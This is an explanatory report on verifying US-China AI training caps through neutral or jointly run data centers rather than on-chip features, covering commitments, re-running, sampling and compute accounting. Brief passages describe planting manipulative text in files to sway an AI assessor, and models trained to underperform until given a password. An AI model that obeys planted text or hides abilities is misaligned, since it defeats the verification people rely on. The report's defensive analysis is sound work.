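# Neutral and jointly operated data centers as an alternative to on-chip verification of AI agreements

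## Why a shared facility might replace features built into chips

A neutral or jointly operated data center is one that rival states would inspect together and that none of them would control alone. Researchers have proposed using such data centers to check agreements that limit AI development, but no such facility appears to exist yet. The main alternative is to build the checks into the chips themselves.

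Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each sends the other a yearly report of its large training runs, and every reported run falls below the cap, but neither government believes the other. A state that secretly exceeded the cap might gain a military or commercial lead over a rival that kept its word. From outside, a data center used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Satellite photographs can show the building and its cooling equipment but not what the machines are calculating.

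The number is invented, but this type of agreement has been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, that caps training and adds verification because the parties would not trust each other. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a short notice of the deal from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no limit on training.

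### What the cap measures

An AI chip, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, is a processor specialized for the huge volumes of simple arithmetic that AI requires. Companies link thousands of these chips into a cluster that works on a single model. Chips are practical to regulate under an agreement because inspectors can count them and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

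A model gets its abilities from training. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the model slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. The result is a long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so companies and governments guard them closely, and any inspection that could expose them is delicate.

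The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. The total depends only on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so a state that knew how many chips its rival owned, and what each did in every hour, could work out whether a run above the cap was possible.

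Scher and Thiergart use a cap on FLOP as a rough stand-in for danger because it is easier to analyze than better rules would be. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal posted on an online forum, expresses doubt that checking FLOP totals alone would be enough. But stricter rules about which data a model may learn from or which safety tests it must pass run into much the same problem, because the other side has to establish which models, data and code the chips actually used.

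### The four verification tasks

The literature calls the state that must show it is keeping an agreement the Prover, and the state or body that checks it the Verifier. In a mutual agreement each state is both. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the Verifier's job into four tasks:

1. **Declared work happened as claimed.** If the Prover reports a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Verifier needs evidence that this run, with this data and code, produced this model.
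2. **Declared work meets the rules.** An honest report can still describe forbidden work. A Prover might openly declare a model and hope that nobody notices a missing safety test.
3. **Declared clusters do no unrecorded work.** A cluster that officially serves a chatbot could train something else in its spare hours.
4. **No hidden clusters exist.** Chips missing from every declaration could carry out the whole forbidden run.

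A Prover who wants to cheat will choose the task where detection is least likely. If the chances of detection are 90, 90, 80 and 20 percent, the system catches a careful cheater about 20 percent of the time. A Prover could also split a forbidden run, doing half in the spare hours of a declared cluster and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the limit for each task at half the overall limit.

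Controlling a building can help with the first three tasks for the chips inside it, but does little about a cluster elsewhere. That matters because Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of any agreement to fail as violations require less computing power.

### What chips could report, and why rivals might distrust them

One way to handle the first three tasks is to have the chips record their own work. An on-chip mechanism is a feature of an AI chip that reports, limits or proves what the chip does. The version in Baker and colleagues' report starts with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can make the chip log its work, and a secret key inside the chip can sign the log so that the Verifier can tell it from a forgery. A second feature, confidential computing, hides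 data while the chip is using it and lets an outsider confirm which program is running. Together, these features could certify that a particular model came from particular data and code without revealing any of the three. A stricter design would stop the chip from running without a current license. If it worked, it would also make a hidden cluster of such chips useless for a forbidden run.

These features are attractive because they observe the calculation itself, while a power meter or network recorder observes only its side effects. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have also introduced or announced forms of confidential computing, which is part of the technology. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined to run safety tests on confidential material.

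Persuading a rival government to rely on features built into chips would be difficult. A new feature protects only new chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimate that new chips would need at least a few years to displace the old ones, so preparation would have to begin years before the agreement could take full effect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that secure designs are at least two years away, and that the new chips would then need more than another year to make up a large share of the world's stock. Replacing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Nvidia shipped roughly that many chips to data centers in 2023 alone. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count, by the research group Epoch AI, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

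Even if the new chips arrived, China would have to satisfy itself that an American chip contained no hidden function, and the United States would have to do the same for a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues doubt that either country could do this by examining finished chips. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. Taking apart a sample of chips gives limited assurance about the rest, because there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Sampling is still useful when a cheater would have to alter many chips, but not when one is enough, for example when a single altered chip gives an outsider access to a whole group of machines and the data they share.

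The remaining option is to watch the chips while engineers design and manufacture them. The obstacle is commercial as much as technical. Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owe part of their lead to trade secrets that joint observation could expose, and Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their home governments to resist. Simpler chips from older production lines are easier to inspect but slower, so states would have to either accept the loss of performance or be unable to rule out a backdoor.

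The record of hardware security is a reason to worry about features built into chips. Baker and colleagues point to several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of large companies, and manufacturers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw once they have sold the chip. A license requirement also raises the fear that whoever issues the licenses could switch off a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues still allow that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, and they think on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. The case against on-chip checks is strongest when two states that distrust each other want an agreement to start soon.

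### Moving trust from the chip to the building

Scher and Thiergart write that greater physical access can often substitute for technical mechanisms that are not ready. Their clearest example is checking where chips are. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in the reply limits how far away it can be. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it elsewhere. Inspectors could instead visit the data center, count the chips, compare a random sample with a register and leave cameras behind. This is technically possible today but politically difficult, because a state has to let foreigners in and let them keep watching.

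A shared facility can replace other on-chip functions in much the same way. The operator of a building can cut the power to every chip from one point, instead of relying on a license lock that makes each chip stop by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this power cutoff as the reliable last resort. Guards and searches can restrict what people carry out of a room, and a single monitored cable can restrict what they send, which replaces the confidential computing that keeps data from leaking out of a chip. An off-chip device, such as a network tap or a power sensor, can record what a group of chips does, so that chips don't have to sign their own logs, while inspectors make sure that nobody has bypassed the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one such device, a gateway that captures traffic between a data center's clusters and the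 outside world.

Physical control is not enough, however, because guards cannot see what the chips are computing. Someone has to compare the recordings with the Prover's declarations, using computers that both sides trust with their secrets. Baker and colleagues call these computers trusted clusters. In the off-site version, the Verifier supplies the machines and protects them from tampering, while the Prover supervises their use and controls what information leaves the room.

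A shared facility would still depend on chip features, but on far fewer chips. Harack and colleagues' scheme strictly requires confidential computing only in the facility that does the checking, not in the much larger clusters that train and run models. Two rivals would then have to agree about one small, closely watched stock of chips instead of millions spread across both countries. Chip features need physical protection wherever they are used, because someone with access to the hardware may be able to defeat confidential computing.

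It is unclear whether two rivals could secure such a building. Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but warn that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution and that joint inspection makes them harder. Scher and Thiergart think mutually trusted computing infrastructure would be hard to achieve. The argument for the building is that it would be easier to inspect than the inside of an advanced chip, because inspectors can walk through it, open its cabinets and trace its cables.

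### The range of designs

Proposals differ in how much of the work they would move into shared premises. The table sets out four basic designs.

| Design | Where large training runs happen | Who runs the chips | What the other side inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected national site | On the Prover's own territory | The Prover or its companies | The Prover's data center |
| Neutral checking center | In national data centers | A neutral operator, for tests only | The center, and the recording equipment at national sites |
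| Shared training center with national halls | In the shared building | Each state, in its own hall | Entrances, cables and power, with agreed access to the halls |
| Shared training center under one body | In the shared building | An international organization | The whole center, including the organization's staff |

The inspected national site requires the least change in ownership. The 2025 draft treaty proposes this arrangement, with each state gathering its chips into facilities that the others can verify. A neutral checking center also leaves the Prover in charge of its own machines and tests only records of the work they did.

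Shared training centers go further. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move growing shares of their computing power to neutral territory in coordinated steps. One layout inferred from that suggestion gives each state a separate hall, where it would train its own models behind its own inner wall, inside an outer wall that all the states watch. If a single international body ran the center instead, the members would pool their chips for a common purpose. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool AI resources verifiable even today, because common institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. Their precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed core industries of former enemies under a joint authority after the Second World War. A state that joined such a center would have to trust fewer foreign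 reports, but it would have much more to lose if the operator or the host country turned against it.

In these proposals, "neutral" can mean that the data center is in a country not closely aligned with either rival, that a body such as an international organization or a third state operates it, or that nothing enters or leaves without both sides' consent, whoever owns the land. One kind of neutrality does not guarantee another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not secure a country's digital sovereignty if foreign entities run the site. By the same reasoning, a location in a neutral country would do little to make a center neutral if an American company managed it.

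Past treaties suggest that two rivals would likely inspect each other rather than rely on a third party. In a dataset of treaties, Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties to two-sided agreements send their own inspectors to each other 95 percent of the time, while agreements among many states use an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. An agreement between only the United States and China might therefore produce a center that is neutral only in how it is controlled, with American and Chinese inspectors at every door and no third party in charge.

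## A neutral data center used only for checking

A neutral checking center only tests records of work done elsewhere. It is a small step compared with a shared training center, because neither state has to move its main stock of chips or train its models abroad.

Harack and colleagues describe a detailed scheme of this kind. They want a data center's owner to be able to keep its computing secret and still prove, when it chooses to, exactly what it ran and that it ran nothing else. In 2025 they knew of no system that achieved this, but they thought existing hardware could come close.

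### One training run, from recording to deletion

Suppose the Prover trains a model at home on 100,000 H100 chips, under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, and declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the cap. At 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, the run takes about two weeks.

While the chips work, recording equipment makes a commitment to each piece of data by passing it through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make another file with the same string. Both states receive the commitments, but only the Prover keeps the underlying data, which include the training examples, the code and the saved states of the model.

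The Prover's chips could issue the commitments through confidential computing, or network hardware could issue them for all traffic between the important machines. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might do both. A Verifier that doubts the Prover's chips could rely on the network hardware alone.

The Verifier then chooses which records to test. It must choose after the commitments exist, because a Prover who knew the choice in advance could keep honest records for those parts only. The Prover encrypts the chosen data so that only a particular machine in the neutral center can decrypt it. If the center has no outside connection, couriers can carry the encrypted drives and the keys separately.

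The center's machines recompute the commitments from the delivered files and compare them with the ones both states already hold. A mismatch means the Prover has delivered something other than the original record. If the commitments match, the agreed tests begin. Confidential computing lets both sides read the test program before it starts, while hiding the Prover's model from the Verifier and the test questions from the Prover, who could otherwise train a model to pass. The tests use the actual data rather than side effects like heat or power use, so they can check detailed rules, such as a ban on certain biological sequences in the training data. Both states learn only the result.

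The center then deletes the Prover's data, and the Prover will want proof of that. One way to provide it is to fill a machine's memory with random numbers, then request randomly chosen pieces of them back within a deadline. A machine that returns the right numbers on time has no room left for a stolen copy. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a pod (a group of chips that work closely together) and hours for its drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun early experiments.

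In a stricter version, the Prover cannot use its new model until the check is over. Hardware at the Prover's site encrypts the trained model with one key from each state, and the Verifier hands over its key once the center has finished checking. A Prover that has paid for two weeks on 100,000 chips then has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Harack and colleagues count this incentive as an advantage, but the arrangement also lets the Verifier delay a rival's most valuable product. If the agreement collapsed before the Verifier handed over its key, the Prover would have to train the model again.

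The center can only check rules that a program can test on digital data. Harack and colleagues warn that a model that uses outside tools, such as the internet, while it runs could carry data in and out of the center, and that this problem may have no solution. This is a serious limitation because developers now build many AI systems around such tools. The safety tests would also have to improve enormously before states could rely on them for an important agreement.

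### How re-running exposes a false record

A commitment prevents later changes to a record, but the record may have been false from the start. A Prover could feed invented data to the recording equipment while the chips did something else. The center can detect this by repeating part of the work, a method Baker and colleagues call partial workload re-execution.

The record of one training segment contains the model's starting state, the data, the code and the model's end state. The center loads the starting state, runs the code on the data and compares its result with the recorded end state. If the chips were busy with a forbidden model during that segment, the Prover has to make up the end state, which will not match the center's result. To get a matching end state, the Prover has to do the declared work, which takes up the computing time it wanted to divert. Adjusting one segment doesn't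 help, because its end state is also the starting state of the next.

A match is still not conclusive. Baker and colleagues also require that it be impractical to produce a matching record without doing the work, and a Prover might get around this by designing data or code so that a calculation that takes little computing gives results that re-run correctly. They list further tests against such forgeries but find it unclear which would be enough. It helps if the Verifier knows how much computing the Prover has, because then the forgery cannot use more computing than the declared run.

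Honest records can also fail to match. AI chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if added from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but to 1,010 if the two 4s are added first. The order can vary with the type of chip, the software, how engineers divide the model among chips and how many examples the chips process together. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference can grow.

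The Verifier could accept results that only approximately match, but a cheater could exploit that tolerance. Harack and colleagues mention that a cheater might smuggle data out in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like rounding noise. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes exact repetition instead. The Prover would avoid calculations whose order depends on which processor finishes first, and would record the settings that affect rounding. When a model is answering prompts, the only one of these settings that changes from moment to moment is the number of requests in a batch, which can be recorded as a single whole number. The author has built an unoptimized emulator that reproduces the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, which is much easier than reproducing a frontier training run on 100,000 chips.

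### How many segments to check

The center does not have to repeat the whole run. Suppose that a share *v* of the segments is false and that the Verifier draws *n* of them at random. One draw misses the false segments with probability 1 − *v*, and all *n* draws miss them with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ. With *v* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the Verifier catches the Prover about 95 percent of the time. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives these values:

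| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, 3/*v* draws give a 95 percent chance of detection, however large the run is.

Whether 1 percent is a good enough target depends on the rule. A Prover who secretly diverted 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster would have the equivalent of 1,000 chips and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the target is probably tight enough for a cap on large runs. It would be far too loose for a ban on giving an existing model some dangerous skill, because that may take only a little extra training.

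The Verifier does not have to catch every false segment, because a single detection exposes a state that is pretending to comply. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adopts the principle, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

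The formula assumes that every check of a false segment succeeds. If checks detect only half of the false segments they examine, 300 draws catch a Prover who falsifies 1 percent of segments 78 percent of the time, and the Verifier needs 600 draws to get back to 95 percent. If a technical fault causes a false alarm in one check in 1,000, an audit of 300 checks will wrongly implicate an honest Prover about 26 percent of the time. Treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give cheaters a ready excuse. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty.

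### How large the center would have to be

The center's size depends on how much of the work it repeats. To re-run 0.1 percent of the work of 100,000 chips at the same pace, it needs about 100 chips of the same type. In the two-week example, the Verifier could divide the run into 300,000 segments, each worth about four seconds of the whole cluster's time, and draw 300 of them. One hundred chips would take about 70 minutes per segment and finish all 300 in two weeks. The center would need more than 100 chips to allow for breakdowns, data transfer, safety tests or a model too large for the memory of 100 chips.

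Storage may be a bigger problem than chips. To re-run a segment, the center needs the model's complete state at the start of that segment. If one saved state takes up five terabytes, 300,000 of them would take up 1.5 million terabytes. The Prover could instead save the state once an hour and recreate any state in between by repeating the work from the last save. Each draw would then take an average of half an hour on the full cluster, and 300 draws would take about six days, a heavy burden on a two-week run. Saving once a minute would cut the total to two and a half hours but would need about 100,000 terabytes. A recreated state would also match its commitment only if the calculation repeated exactly, so the rounding problem affects how much storage and computing the check needs, as well as its reliability.

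### Work that nobody recorded

Sampling can only test records that exist. If the Prover finishes the declared run and then bypasses the recording equipment to train a second model, every sample from the declared run will pass, no matter how many the Verifier draws.

Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the recorded work with what the cluster could have done. In a month, the 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations, and the declared run accounts for about half of that. The Prover has to explain the rest, perhaps as service to customers or idle time. The Verifier can test those explanations because customer requests leave their own records and idle chips draw much less power. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors for these checks. Hidden work should make the declared work look unnecessarily slow, make the chips use more power than the declared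 work requires, or produce an unexpected pattern in the measurements.

The obvious way to cheat is to understate the chips' efficiency. If the chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed but the Prover claims that the declared work runs at 30 percent, it can hide a quarter of the cluster's capacity. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that quarter could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. The Verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how fast the declared work should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Re-running the work helps a little. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an exact replay can reveal how the Prover divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together, and a simulation could use this information to estimate the expected speed. The Verifier could also fill the unused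 memory with random numbers, as in the deletion test, to leave no room for a second model.

Accounting is likely to be less precise than sampling. With a 5 percent margin of error, a cheater on the same cluster could hide enough work to reach the cap in about 19 months, compared with almost eight years for a Prover who falsified 1 percent of the records. Inspecting more segments would not eliminate that difference. Baker and colleagues therefore think external sensors suit a period when a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. That period shortens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

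### Whose machines do the checking

A center is useful only if both states accept the results its machines produce. For this, Harack and colleagues rely on confidential computing and joint monitoring of the hardware. But Nvidia did not design confidential computing in its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on how well both states can inspect and guard the machines.

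In the off-site trusted cluster described by Baker and colleagues, the Verifier can trust the result because it owns the computers. The Prover controls the room, so it can block radio signals, watch the screens, search the operators when they leave and limit the outgoing data to the expected verdict. The Prover has to trust the room and its own guards, but it does not need to examine the Verifier's chips.

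The Verifier has to re-run code written for the Prover's chips. If it uses the same type of chip, those chips may contain a backdoor. Having the Prover translate the code for the Verifier's chips avoids this risk but brings back the differences in rounding. The Verifier could also simulate the Prover's chips in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing. At that rate, repeating 0.1 percent of a run would take ten times as much computing as the run itself.

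The 2026 design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is meant to remove the need for any chip that both states trust. Network taps at the Prover's data center issue the commitments, and the checking takes place in an isolated room in the same facility, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The room contains at least three small clusters from separate supply chains. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Optical splitters, which are simply glass fibers fused together, send every cluster the same input. Each cluster independently re-runs the sampled work, and a verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree. If the Verifier's cluster put stolen data in its output, that output would differ from the Prover's cluster's output and would not leave the room.

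Each cluster also uses separate components for security and speed. A small, simple computer sends the inputs to a fast commercial AI chip but withholds the Prover's claimed answer, then compares the chip's result with it. A compromised chip cannot fake a match because it never receives that answer. Inspectors from both states would need to examine only the parts without computing logic, such as the splitters, one-way cables and enclosures.

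A malicious machine could still leak information by disagreeing on purpose, because the missing verdict would pass one bit to the Verifier. The draft therefore calls for an agreed limit on the number of faults, with an investigation if the machines exceed it.

For the training run followed here, the network taps are the bigger problem. A model that answers customers can run on a pod of a few hundred chips, and a tap on the pod's outside connection captures the prompts and answers. But a training run spreads over the whole cluster, so the states would have to treat the entire cluster as one unit or tap its internal links. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single internal tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so these taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic.

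The 2026 design also needs a checking room in every monitored data center, and each room is another place where secrets could leak. A variant considered in the same proposal would use fewer, shared rooms, to which the Prover would send encrypted data. The three clusters could equally be placed in a neutral building. As in Harack and colleagues' scheme, there would be only one place to guard, but unlike that scheme, this one would not depend on confidential computing in a chip that one of the rivals distrusts. The drawback is that sensitive records would have to leave the Prover's premises, and one successful theft from the center could expose both states' secrets.

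### Human assessors

Some questions may be too vague or too new for an automated test. Harack and colleagues therefore consider letting people examine selected data inside the center, either until better tests exist or when the automated results look wrong. Microsoft and Huawei set some precedent for this by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. People would probably be most useful for reviewing short documents, such as a plan for how a model will operate. A training data set can contain petabytes of data, and a human assessor may notice little in it that software would miss.

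Human assessors pose a problem because nobody can wipe their memories. In the proposed arrangement, the Prover must consent to each piece of data an assessor sees, and the assessor may transmit only one bit per judgment, indicating whether the material complies. The channel could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside the building. One bit reveals very little, but an assessor could leak a typical encryption key through 256 dishonest judgments, so the Prover would have to limit the number of judgments as well as their length.

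The assessors might also have to accept restrictions on their lives. A moderate restriction would bar them from working for any state or leading AI company for several years. An extreme one would require them to live and work in isolated places for years. Harack and colleagues consider the extreme restriction unworkable in most situations, but possibly worth keeping as an option for a dispute that would otherwise end the agreement.

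An AI model could do some of this work, and the center could erase the model's memory afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one protocol in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. But the Prover controls the files and might plant text in them that manipulates the model into a favorable answer.

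### Tests so far

None of these proposals includes a working example of such a center, and the 2026 design is a working draft with no prototype of the whole system. The evidence comes from separate parts of the system. The British pilot with Anthropic involved a government agency and a cooperating company, a much easier setting than two rival states.

Nuclear arms control offers a closer parallel. Researchers built CIVET, which uses simple, fully inspectable hardware to analyze radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also reports that three decades of work on mutually trusted electronics for nuclear treaties succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Repeating a segment of AI training takes some of the most complex chips, so the draft relies on comparing several machines.

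Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the center unnecessary. They are a cryptographic method that lets the Prover show that a calculation was correct without giving anyone the data. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged such proofs impractical at scale. In one test of a system called zkLLM, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation the same chip could do in about a second.

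*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more optimistic because the Prover would have to prove only a random sample of requests. It estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the Verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. These figures are for answering prompts, and the proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so they could not readily replace re-running segments of a training run.

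## Training frontier models inside a shared data center

A shared training center would hold the chips and the models, which a checking center leaves in each country, so the states could watch a large run as it happened instead of testing records of it later. Suppose the United States and China keep the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP for their national data centers but allow bigger runs in one shared building with 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100 chip). One of them wants to train a model there with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Harack and colleagues describe most of the steps such a run would need, though not as a single procedure.

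### A run from delivery to release

Before any training, both states have to accept the chips. If one state tested them alone, the other could suspect it of tampering. Taking turns would not help much, because the last state to test the chips could still tamper with them. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a joint facility where engineers from both sides examine the same hardware together. The chips then go into pods inside monitored enclosures. AI chips break down often, and every replacement means opening an enclosure, so the Verifier would want an inspector at each repair. Nobody knows yet how much this would slow the center down.

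The state that wants the training run then brings in its code and data, on encrypted drives or through a gateway that records all traffic. The code and data together form a training plan, which should contain everything needed to reproduce the model. This includes the model's starting point, which is easy to overlook. Developers normally start a new model from random numbers, but a state could cheat by bringing in a model it had already trained at home with 10²⁶ FLOP and declaring it new. To rule this out, Harack and colleagues suggest that the state take its random numbers from a source the Verifier can check.

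Automated tests on the center's checking machines search the plan for banned data or methods and compare its computing budget with the limit. States might ban data that could help someone build chemical or nuclear weapons. The training chips stay locked until the plan passes, so a plainly forbidden run never starts. The lock could also let the Verifier delay a rival's project. An agreed list of tests and a deadline for completing them would reduce that risk, but states could still disagree about whether the list covers a new training method.

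The training itself takes about 145 days. Recorders make commitments to the traffic between pods, and the checking machines rerun random segments of the training, as they would in a neutral checking center. In the shared building they can also examine data that developers normally discard, such as the weight adjustments the chips calculate at each step. They can also test unfinished versions of the model, and the states could stop the run if a forbidden ability appeared. These tests run many times, so they have to be automatic and use little compute. The Verifier would probably want to run them on adjacent machines, because the Prover would have a better chance of extracting the secret test questions if the tests ran on the training chips.

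After the training run, the checkers have time for slower tests. They can confirm that the declared plan produced this model, then look for abilities that the plan did not reveal. A dishonest developer can train a model to perform badly until it receives a password. One way to detect this is to train a copy of the model a little further and see whether the hidden skill appears.

Finally, the states have to decide what happens to the weights. The owner could remove them from the center, but the center could not then detect further training for a forbidden purpose. The weights could instead stay in the building, with users accessing the model through a monitored connection, or move to another secured site, perhaps encrypted so that unlocking them requires a key from each state.

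### Separate halls or one pooled cluster

If two states each had a national hall of 50,000 H100-equivalents, each could train its own 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model in about 290 days. If they pooled the chips and took turns, the first state would have its model after 145 days and the second after 290. Pooling would give one side a lead of almost five months without finishing both models any sooner, so rivals that wanted separate models would probably choose national halls.

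Separate halls also let each state use the chips and software it knows. American engineers could bring Nvidia chips and Chinese engineers Huawei chips. A break-in at one hall would expose only one side's work. But each hall is almost an inspected national site behind a shared outer wall, because the Verifier still has to determine what the Prover's chips are doing without seeing the Prover's secrets. In a pooled cluster, both states can examine a single stock of chips, but they have to erase every trace of one run before the next begins, and the second user may still worry about what the first left in the machines' built-in software.

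Many of these problems disappear if the states train one model together and jointly own the code, the data and the result. People sometimes call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares it to the International Space Station and says members could share the cost of a large cluster. The center could lend computing power to any big research project or train frontier models itself. Its members would have to agree on what a model is for and who may use it. The United States and China might agree on a model for medical research, but it is hard to imagine them sharing one that finds weaknesses in military networks.

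### What moving the training would improve

Harack and colleagues list several advantages of pooling large amounts of computing power in neutral data centers. One is political, since a state with chips abroad has more to lose by leaving the agreement, and the others concern verifying compliance.

The most convincing argument is that data doesn't have to leave the building to be checked. In the earlier example, the Verifier drew 300 segments, and each saved state of the model took up five terabytes. Sending 300 states to a distant checking center over a 10-gigabit-per-second line would take about two weeks. Links inside one building can be far faster, and there are fewer copies, couriers and outside connections for a thief to attack. This helps only with data that the run produces. The code and training data still have to come in from outside, and the weights, which are the most valuable secret,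 still leave the building if the owner takes them home at the end.

Harack and colleagues also expect a neutral data center to be "somewhat more trustworthy" for the Verifier than one run by the Prover, even if the Prover tries hard to be open. This seems right, since the Verifier would help control the doors and cables from the first day. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of secure processors attached to AI chips, such control could let a data center's users show that no large forbidden run took place there, if the data center produces checkable records of nearly all its significant work. However, the arrangement makes the Prover more vulnerable, because it has to run its most secret project in a building that a rival helps to guard.

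The claim that fewer sites would need monitoring is weaker, at least for a center of this size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the shared center would equal 6 percent of one company's computing power. It would hold less than 1 percent of the world total given in The Decoder's news report *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026). Inspectors would save work only if states moved most of their chips into shared buildings or shut down much of what they had at home.

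A shared center could still simplify the remaining inspections. If large runs are legal only there, inspectors at a national site do not have to judge whether a large run followed the rules, because any such run is a violation. They could also make a large run physically difficult by limiting the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart describe. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an external link just wide enough for text prompts and answers, which is much too narrow for the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing the Prover's code.

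### Size, power and cost

The run takes 145 days, five times the 29 days that the same number of chips would need to reach the cap. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024 was about the size of the shared center. Two years later, the largest had about 11 times as much computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first by power in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second by power but first by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own chips and is closer in size to the shared center than either of these.

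| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Time to complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 179 days |
| Shared center in the example | 100,000 | about 80 to 210 MW | 145 days |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 1,037 MW | 18 days |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 824 MW | 14 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 946 MW | 13 days |

Each training time is how long a run would take if a whole site worked on it at 40 percent of the site's theoretical speed, although real sites often divide their chips among many jobs. The computing capacities of the three American sites are Epoch's projections from June 2026. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

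The range for the shared center comes from scaling the other sites. At Abilene's efficiency it would need about 80 megawatts, and at Horinger's about 210. Two national halls with different chips could therefore have very different electricity bills for the same training. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate, for a total of roughly 100 to 300 megawatts. Even the upper figure is well below what the largest sites use.

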